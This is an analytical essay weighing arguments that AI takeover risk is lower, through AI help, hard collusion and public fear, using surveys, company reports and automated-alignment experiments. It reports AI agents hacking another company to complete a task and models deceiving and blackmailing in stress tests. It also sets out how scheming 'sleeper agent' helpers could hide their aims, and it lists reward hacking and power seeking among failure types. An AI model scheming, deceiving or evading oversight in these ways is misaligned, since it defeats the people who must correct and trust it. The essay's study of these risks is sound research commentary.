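# Three arguments for lower AI risk: help from AI systems, the difficulty of AI collusion, and rising public fear

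## The case for high AI risk and three replies to it

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and that humanity could die out as a result. They disagree about how large this danger is. Some think disaster is close to certain if companies build machines much more intelligent than people. Others accept most of the same premises but still expect humanity to survive. Three of their reasons are that AI systems will help people prevent disaster, that many AI systems would find it hard to work together against people, and that growing public fear will force caution.

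### The takeover argument

All three reasons are replies to a single argument. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, wrote it out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) in order to look for holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). With the question of timing pulled out as a step of its own, it runs roughly like this:

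1. Companies build AI systems that are more capable than the most capable people and that pursue goals.
2. The systems' goals are misaligned, badly enough that the future they would bring about is worthless to people.
3. The systems, singly or together, are able to defeat human resistance.
4. They act before anyone stops them.

The first step rests largely on commercial incentives. Customers will pay for a system that works towards a goal by itself because it saves them the labour of deciding every move. As for capability, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement is evidence of what insiders expect, and it doesn't specify when AI research might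 be automated.

Misalignment, in the second step, means that an AI system's aims differ from those its developers intended. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) presents the attack as an example of a wider tendency in AI models to put a good test score above what their designers wanted.

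According to the argument, even a modest difference in aims can be harmful, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so agents with different goals end up competing for the same resources. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would compete for energy if there were too little for both projects.

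The third step makes takeover possible. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. If AI systems ran most factories, power grids and armed forces and refused to hand them back, that would be a takeover even if nobody was hurt. Grace describes a fast route, through new weapons or a burst of self-improvement, and a slow one, in which AI systems accumulate wealth and power because they are better than people at getting them. A takeover-capable AI is a system, or group of systems, that could carry out a takeover if it tried.

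Engineers would presumably switch off a system that showed hostile aims while it was still weak. So the fourth step holds only if a system becomes dangerous very quickly or conceals its aims until it can win.

Grace finds gaps at every step. A program might tidy a house through a large collection of reflexes, without searching for strange new ways to make it tidy. An AI system that learns from human examples may end up with aims close enough to human ones, since people's values also differ and they mostly live with the differences. The three replies don't depend on either point. They concern what would keep AI systems from winning even if some are goal-directed and badly misaligned.

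### Alexander's question: before or after?

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, is the clearest single statement of all three arguments. Alexander put the risk that AI kills everyone at "probably around 33%", but admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

He concedes that an AI system can have one obsessive goal, that such a goal would be misaligned, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could escape any confinement and invent a weapon that kills everybody at once. He calls that system the world-killer. But the AI systems of 2023 had no coherent goals, mostly did what users asked, and could neither escape nor invent superweapons, and he expects many generations of systems between them and the world-killer. These can be called intermediate AI, meaning systems that can do valuable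 expert work but are not capable of takeover. The leading models of 2026 are an example. Mother Jones describes them as already superhuman at mathematics, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, rates the risk from current models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Alexander thinks people can get useful work out of such systems in several cases. The systems may have no aims of their own and simply answer questions. Their aims may match ours in the situations they were trained on, so people can use them only in those situations. Or their aims may differ from ours while people are still strong enough to coerce them or bargain with them.

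The world-killer, meanwhile, has a very hard job. It must invent superweapons alone and in secret, with people on the lookout for it. Einstein and von Neumann were not intelligent enough for that, so AI systems at the level of human geniuses, and perhaps far beyond it, should exist first. Those systems would work in the open, with all the computing power, data and experiments that people could give them. Alexander sees four ways in which this might save everyone:

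- Millions of systems as able as Einstein, working for what amounts to centuries, solve the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the intended aims).
- Engineers watch each generation fail and build up a kit of fixes that mostly carry over to the next.
- The failures frighten people into slowing AI development down.
- The helpers close off lines of attack in advance. If they warn that some virus could become a superpathogen, millions of them can work on vaccines before any hostile system is able to use it.

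He then asks whether a world-killing AI that can succeed under the worst conditions will come before helpful systems that can work out how to stop it under the best conditions. He thinks the helpful systems will come first.

The wording makes "after" easy to believe because it sets a lone attacker under siege against a defender with every advantage. But "after" may not be enough, since someone has to put the helpers to work on prevention, and they need time to finish. In 2023 Alexander imagined genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s, which leaves around a decade. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave a 50% chance by 2034 to AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That roughly matches his earlier schedule for the helpers, but the plan's safety depends on how long the gap after that lasts. A commenter raised the same worry about *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*,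 a post on an AI safety forum. The post gave as a reason for optimism that the first AI systems to transform the economy could be "really dumb" in many ways. The commenter answered that most of the risk comes from the overwhelming superintelligences a few years later.

### When the helpers are schemers

Alexander then gives the pessimists' version, in which the story is the same except that the helpers are scheming. They behave as people want while hiding other aims and waiting for a chance to act on them. He calls them "sleeper agents".

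His example is an AI system that engineers train to make cake. Training goes slightly wrong, and the system ends up wanting a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this want 94%, and a bizarre crystal of no interest to any human satisfies it 99.9%. The system knows that people would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it keeps baking. An American who secretly served the Soviet Union would reason in the same way and spend years getting into the CIA rather than promote the Soviet cause openly. Few people can keep that up, because they lie badly, grow fond of their friends and want ordinary lives, but an AI system might have none of these weaknesses.

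If the AI helpers are scheming, all four hopes fail together. The helpers provide a solution to alignment that is convincing but wrong. Engineers fix only the visible faults, so the hidden ones remain. There is no frightening failure, because schemers gain nothing from an obvious one. An AI defence force made up of schemers is like an anti-Soviet regiment made up of Soviet spies. Worse, the schemers can help build whatever would destroy the world.

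Alexander named six things that would determine which story is right. The first is coherence, meaning how single-mindedly a system pursues one goal. He expected people to die if AI systems become highly coherent at something like IQ 150, but to muddle through if that happens only at IQ 1,000. The second is whether AI systems would side with one another or with people, and the third is how much easier it is to check a solution to alignment than to find one. The fourth is how hard superweapons are to build. An AI that killed everyone with an ordinary plague would soon lose its electricity, unless it had either an economy that robots already run or self-replicating machines the size of large molecules, which some scientists consider impossible. The fifth is whether AI ability jumps suddenly, which would skip the stage when AI systems could help people. Alexander conceded that some people think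 nearly everything depends on this. The sixth is what people would do if they caught a few AI systems scheming. He was "not too optimistic" about that, though the alarm over the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had cheered him a little, and he therefore considered the reply from public fear the weakest of the three.

Since then, Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings, as Financial Express reports. So intermediate AI can deceive. But the researchers designed those situations to bring out such behaviour, and deceiving in a test is far from hiding a settled aim for years. The evidence is also skewed towards models that scheme clumsily, since tests catch those first.

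### What the numbers measure

Alexander listed other people's estimates as they stood in early 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% and the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%. The median machine-learning researcher gave 5 to 10%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20%, and the average person working on alignment about 30%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 35%, Holden Karnofsky 50% on "a somewhat related question", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, above 90%.

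These figures describe more than one event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a later list, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or any existential catastrophe. It lists Christiano at 46%, far above his number in Alexander's list, but the two figures are probably answers to different questions.

Surveys have the advantage of asking everyone the same question. AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according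 to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Only about one in ten people invited to take the survey replied, and the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that four differently worded versions in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. This does less to address the concern about who replies. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median was about 50%. Expertise in AI may not make the estimates much more reliable either, since a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety.

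The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a narrower event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. A takeover that left people alive would not count. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026. The median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

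Individual researchers have recently estimated the risk over shorter periods. In September 2026 Hubinger gave his personal view that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for the same event. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. These estimates are much more pessimistic than the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, which has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization",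 which is a broader category than extinction.

By November 2026 Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quotes him, calls that timeline an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

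### What a reason for lower risk does

The takeover argument is a chain of steps, so its probability is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.34, close to Alexander's figure. A reply that halves the third probability halves the total to about 0.17, but it doesn't change the other steps or address the risk of people using AI to kill on purpose.

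The three replies press on different links:

- On the argument from help, intermediate AI will do alignment research and build defences before any takeover-capable AI exists. That makes misalignment less likely (step 2) and human resistance harder to defeat (step 3).
- On the argument from the difficulty of collusion, which the engineer Eric Drexler has made at length, AI systems with different aims have no special reason to side with one another against people, and a large plot would need communication that people could notice. That lowers step 3 wherever no single system can win alone.
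- On the argument from public fear, visible failures will push voters and governments to slow AI development or police it, and a majority of Americans already see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That makes it less likely that companies build the most dangerous systems soon (step 1) and more likely that someone stops them in time (step 4).

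A reply can also give a reason to raise the estimated risk. If people hand their defences to AI helpers that turn out to be schemers, step 3 becomes more probable than it would have been without help. Someone can also have a good reason for hope and still estimate a very high risk. In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (2023), an Anthropic researcher argued that nobody is entitled to high confidence in doom, meaning that AI strips all humans of power before the end of the century. In the comments, the same researcher called a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% one.

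## Will useful AI help arrive before dangerous AI?

AI can be very useful without making anyone safer. A model that writes most of an AI company's software saves the engineers a lot of work, but if they spend the time they save on building a more dangerous model sooner, the risk goes up. So the argument from help needs some premises to connect usefulness with lower risk:

1. Intermediate AI exists for some time before takeover-capable AI does.
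2. Intermediate AI can do work that bears on the danger, such as alignment research or closing the security holes that a hostile system would use.
3. People can use that work safely, even if some of the systems that produced it are scheming.
4. The protective work gets done faster than the danger grows.

Some of the work AI systems do will probably be relevant. Anthropic has already reported a trial in which an automated researcher did better than six experienced safety researchers on a set of alignment benchmarks. How safely people can use such work depends on how well they can tell sound research from a convincing fake. The argument also assumes that help will arrive before the danger and outpace it, and either assumption could fail even if every AI helper were honest.

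### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research at today's speed, and that dangerous AI is 15 years away. Now suppose that AI helpers speed up both safety research and the research that leads to dangerous AI.

| Case | Safety work finished after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20 years | 15 years |
| AI makes both five times faster | 4 years | 3 years |
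| AI makes danger come five times faster and safety work ten times faster, except for the 30% that is human checking | 7.4 years | 3 years |

If AI makes both safety research and the development of dangerous AI five times faster, it is very useful, since research that would have taken decades takes a few years. But dangerous AI still arrives before the safety research is finished, because both have sped up equally.

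In the last case, the help favours safety but still isn't enough. People have to check results, which makes up 30% of the work and takes 6 years, and nobody can speed that up. The other 14 years of work shrink to 1.4, for a total of 7.4 years.

To finish within 3 years, safety researchers would need to work about 6.7 times faster overall. If 30% of their work can't be sped up, even a helper that does the rest instantly would make them only 3.3 times faster. The tenfold helper would be enough only if human checking made up no more than about 5.5% of the work.

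A pause in building dangerous AI could also let safety research finish first. If AI help makes both efforts five times faster, safety research finishes one year late, so a pause of slightly over a year would be enough, provided that safety research continued at full speed. Without AI help, the pause would have to last more than five years. AI help can therefore make a pause much more valuable even when it doesn't by itself change which effort finishes first.

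Engineers call the limit in the last case Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slowest part takes up most of the time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as its AI model, Claude, writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same problem for society as a whole and calls it "asymmetric acceleration". If technology moved ten times faster while people and institutions stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. That would help a lot of alignment research, which is mostly computer science, but for the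 same reason it would also help research that makes AI more capable. People would still need about as long as they do now to decide whether to trust a result or stop a training run.

Bottlenecks could also delay dangerous AI. If 30% of capability research also needed people, and the rest went ten times faster, dangerous AI would take about 5.6 years to arrive in this example. It would still arrive before the safety work was finished, but by a much smaller margin than when only safety research has the bottleneck.

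### Has progress been gradual?

People are most likely to get a period of useful help if AI improves gradually. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander took comfort that each new GPT model had been better than the last by a roughly predictable amount. He contrasted this with a worry he associated with the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that general intelligence might be a specific thing that developers suddenly hit upon. On this view, perhaps 999 out of 1,000 training runs produce a harmless bundle of rules of thumb and one produces a dangerous agent. An AI system might then go from below average human ability to far beyond any genius with almost nothing in between.

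The evidence since then mostly favours gradual progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress clearly accelerated in 2024 but has been fairly steady since, which is very different from the kind of jump Soares feared.

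The index also rises predictably with the computing power that companies use for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relationship has looked close to regular over many orders of magnitude. In the paper's figures, ten times the computing power adds about 15 points. This pattern makes a sudden leap from a slightly larger training run less likely, although it can't rule one out.

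An average can hide sudden changes in particular skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. The most capable models are also harder to measure. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that one Anthropic model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. The index also doesn't measure coherence. Alexander allowed that coherence could jump without a jump in intelligence, in which case the benchmark scores might look ordinary.

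Even if progress stays gradual, the period of useful help could be short. Its length depends on how much more capable a system must be to take over than to do good alignment research. Alexander thought this gap would be very small if self-replicating molecular machines are easy to build. Yudkowsky has imagined a system at about von Neumann's level secretly training a second AI to design them. If such machines are impossible, there may be no single AI that could destroy the world, and Alexander thought the worry would then be something more like a revolt of AI workers. The Epoch index measures what AI systems can do, so it can't show how hard a takeover would be.

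There is good evidence that some useful help comes before takeover-capable AI, because AI already provides some. There is much less evidence that people will have this help for long enough before takeover-capable AI arrives.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI models that could do safety research may also shorten the time available for it, because companies use the same models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of this development work AI now does.

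Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts this share at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was at level 5.

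The increase is striking, but Anthropic's own models judged how much the company relies on them, which is an obvious weakness in the measurement. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then looked into how the company does those tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

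OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments, but the company's computing power had grown too, so AI help can't account for all of the increase.

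Companies' own evidence on this subject warrants caution. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely. For the same reason, the September finding that Claude does nothing entirely by itself is not very reassuring if Claude makes the people who supervise it much faster.

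### Could AI progress start to feed itself?

If better AI improves AI research, which in turn produces better AI, the danger could grow much faster than it does now. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when this loop would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

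- **The return to research**, meaning how much more efficient training methods become as research effort grows. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
- **The productivity gain**, meaning how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity.
- **The capability gain**, meaning how many index points companies get from more efficient methods. They use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.

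The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so one extra index point must raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point has raised it by about 9% since companies launched coding agents. The product is therefore roughly 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5), which is too low, although they think it is rising.

The estimate is very rough, because the 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which is close to the kind of evidence that METR distrusts. The estimate is also compatible with fast progress. Companies are still adding researchers and computing power, and a loop that can't sustain itself can still increase the progress they get from each new investment. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

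The argument from help depends on which kinds of work AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as making an algorithm run more efficiently. Companies could then make AI more capable quickly while it remained much less useful for research that is harder to judge, which may include a good deal of safety research.

But they also describe a way in which this acceleration could stall. If training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other eventually uses nearly all the resources, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. They call the result a "growth spurt". Human researchers' judgement, data or computing power for experiments could each be the bottleneck. Such a stall would be very good for safety researchers, who could keep using the AI help they already had while the danger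 grew more slowly.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a general stall in AI progress unlikely because it sees no sign yet of flattening. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after its target date for an AI research intern. Company targets are weak evidence of what will happen, but both companies are planning for the period of limited, supervised help to be short.

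### How much of the help goes to safety

The optimists' best answer is that AI could soon provide an enormous amount of help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency gains let companies run about ten times as many AI workers each year on the same hardware, while the amount of hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase the number of AI workers 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI research effort ever matched human research effort, it would far exceed it almost immediately.

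But as the illustration showed, even a lot of help for safety researchers isn't enough if everyone else gets just as much. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%.

The 6% probably understates the safety effort. Reuters notes that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also often needs less computing power than training a leading model, as IT之家 points out. If AI-run research is twice as likely to be about safety, as the 12% suggests, AI help may be favouring safety, which is what the argument needs. But these figures cover one week at one company, use that company's own definition of safety work, and measure computing power rather than results.

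Publication counts are less encouraging. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear downward trend in the share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety. The author suggests that the company's product teams may simply have become more vocal. The count also gives major and minor results equal weight.

OpenAI's September report gives no comparable share. It says one reason to automate research is that doing so could help solve alignment, but adds that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Computing power also doesn't go to safety research by default. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall in computing power within a week.

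This is far from Alexander's hopeful scenario, in which the helpers get as much computing power as they can use. Anthropic and OpenAI could move towards that scenario by spending more on safety, so the present share reflects their priorities more than it reflects what AI help could achieve.

### Yudkowsky and Drexler on what weak systems can do

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. In an online exchange with Drexler, he accepted that developers might keep some fairly weak general AI systems from working together against people. He asked what anyone would then do with those systems that would "flip the tables strongly enough" to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. On this view, the weaker systems have to change the world so much that a stronger system built by somebody less careful can't destroy it, and writing good papers isn't enough to do that.

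Drexler thought it was clear, at least in outline, how people could use AI to protect themselves before stronger systems exist. The systems that Yudkowsky calls weak can still be excellent at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and finding holes in a defence, so people can use them to design and build protection. The defenders move first, can gather as many physical resources as they need, and can limit what a later opponent can obtain. Strong systems could then make any plans, "but with limited effect".

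If Drexler is right, the AI helpers have an easier job than solving alignment. They only need to stop an untrustworthy system from winning, and they might manage that much sooner than the 20 years of safety work in the illustration could produce a system that people can trust.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thought people would have a better, though still bad, chance with a single system that thinks only about nanotechnology and sets off an alarm if it starts to think about minds. He preferred this to several AI systems watching one another, partly because he expected sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate. Another participant agreed with Drexler that specialised systems could do enough, but expected less careful researchers to build a powerful general system first.

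That last worry now looks weaker in one respect. General models can already do a lot of bounded research and engineering under supervision, so developers didn't need to find a separate specialised system for each job. Drexler's idea of what weak systems could do has held up fairly well.

The six months are a bigger problem for him. AI can speed up the design of a defence, but people still have to approve it, pay for it and build it. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his figure, and the steady rise of the Epoch index doesn't support or refute it, since nobody knows what score a system capable of takeover would get.

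A stronger system might face physical delays as well. One participant told Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would need many intermediate steps and a large amount of labour, probably by robots, however intelligent its designer was. If that's true, defenders would have time to respond while a misaligned system gathered equipment and ran experiments. If the system could win with very little physical work, defenders would need most of their defences in place before it existed. They would have to start building them while AI systems were still weak, and probably before most people were convinced that stronger ones were coming.

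## Can AI systems do alignment research that people can trust?

Suppose an AI system does a year's worth of alignment research overnight. If people then need a year to find out whether the research is right, they have gained very little. If they skip the checking, they may build the next system on a mistake. So the value of the help depends on its checkability, meaning how much easier the work is to verify than to produce. A finished sudoku is very checkable, since it can take an hour to solve and a minute to confirm, while a claim that some diet prevents dementia forty years later is much less checkable.

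### Calculus, gravity and an unexplained prompt

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander imagines that an AI system more intelligent than any human genius hands people a paper called "The Solution To Alignment". They could never have written it themselves, but the question is whether they could tell if it was right.

An alignment paper written by an AI system might be like calculus. It took Newton to invent calculus, but anyone who uses it can confirm that it gives correct answers. People could check such a solution for subtle errors before using it, so it would matter much less whether the system that wrote it was scheming.

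Or the system might hand over a string of meaningless characters and tell people to use it as a prompt for their next model. Even if the next model then behaved very well, that wouldn't show whether it was aligned or scheming, because both kinds of model would behave well at this stage. People would be relying on the honesty of the system that wrote the string.

A friend of Alexander's pointed out that the calculus case is less comforting than it looks, because people who can use an idea may not be able to find its flaw. Many high school students can follow Newton's theory of gravity, which predicted the motions of the planets extremely well for about two centuries, but it took Einstein to work out that the theory was subtly wrong.

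Gravity is probably the most worrying of these comparisons. Newton's theory works almost perfectly in ordinary conditions and goes badly wrong only where gravity is very strong. An alignment method could likewise work on every model people have tried it on and fail on a much more capable one. Physicists also lost very little by being wrong about gravity for two hundred years.

Alexander answers that there may be several routes to alignment, some easier to check than others. His example is interpretability, which means working out what a model is computing from what happens inside it. If an AI system offered a new interpretability method, people could try it on many test models. They could train some of those models to have a particular hidden aim and see whether the method finds it. A model might still learn to disguise its thoughts, but the system that invented the method would find it hard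 to convince people that a useless method worked.

### How people check different kinds of alignment work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about research in general in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Some research can be judged by whether a score went up. Most science has no single score, but people can run experiments to see whether a theory predicts the results. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think hard and argue. He considers humanity's record good in the sciences and much weaker in conceptual research, where experts often never agree.

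Alignment research includes all of these:

| Alignment task | How people can check the result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model flatter its users less | Compare its scores before and after, on tests the researcher never saw | The tests may miss the cases that matter |
| Explain why a model lies in some situations | Use the explanation to predict new experiments | It may hold only for the models in those experiments |
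| Judge whether a training method will work on a much more capable system | Experts argue from indirect evidence | Nobody can safely run the decisive test |
| Decide whether a new system is safe enough to use | Experts weigh all the evidence together | Many results may share one false assumption |

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry most about the tasks in the last two rows. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call these "hard-to-supervise", meaning that they have no clear standard of success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. A vague standard is harmless by itself. For example, anyone can check whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for recognising one.

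### Ten failures that people can measure

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from the first row. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them retrain small, freely available models to fix ten failures:

- sycophancy: giving up a true answer because the user believes something else
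- jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request that somebody has disguised
- prompt injection: obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking: taking harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage the model doesn't need
- deception: saying something under pressure that the model knows to be false
- hallucination: making claims that the source in front of the model doesn't support
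- social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes
- privacy violation: revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't
- reward hacking: satisfying a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without signalling what the model doesn't know

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour and shared the score with the other four. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used the test questions or copied a more capable model's behaviour.

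Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An automated researcher therefore couldn't score well by ignoring the hardest test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

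It worked for all ten failures. Anthropic says it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method also beat the untrained model every time on an extra benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. It usually did better in Petri too, an automated audit that draws a model into conversations likely to bring out bad behaviour, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests seems to have mattered a lot, because methods the automated researchers tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

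*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an AI agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both projects came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

### How the automated researchers compared with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

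The contest was quite uneven, though. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, whereas the automated researchers made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and learned from every score. Because the scores are slightly random, the best of 150 will also overstate a little how good the method is. Chen and colleagues give these reasons for not treating the contest as a direct comparison.

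The result for deception depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In Anthropic's figures, the best method in each automated run closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

Even so, the automated researchers don't have to be better than people to be very useful here. They cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The automated researchers also needed surprisingly little direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea went about as well as 30 runs without one.

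Human ideas may still have been necessary, because every run began with a survey of what people had published. On sycophancy, 98% of the automated methods built on one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. The automated researchers worked fast, but mostly by choosing, combining and tuning existing ideas.

Another experiment comes closer to supporting the argument from help. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples.

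A less capable model can therefore do a large part of the measurable work of aligning its successor. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Sonnet was also aiming at the audit that produced the final score, so some of the improvement may not extend beyond it.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. They didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the 28. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare. Others may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. Each experiment on those failures would take far longer than half an hour, so alignment research might fall behind capabilities.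 Anthropic first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

### The same model on open questions

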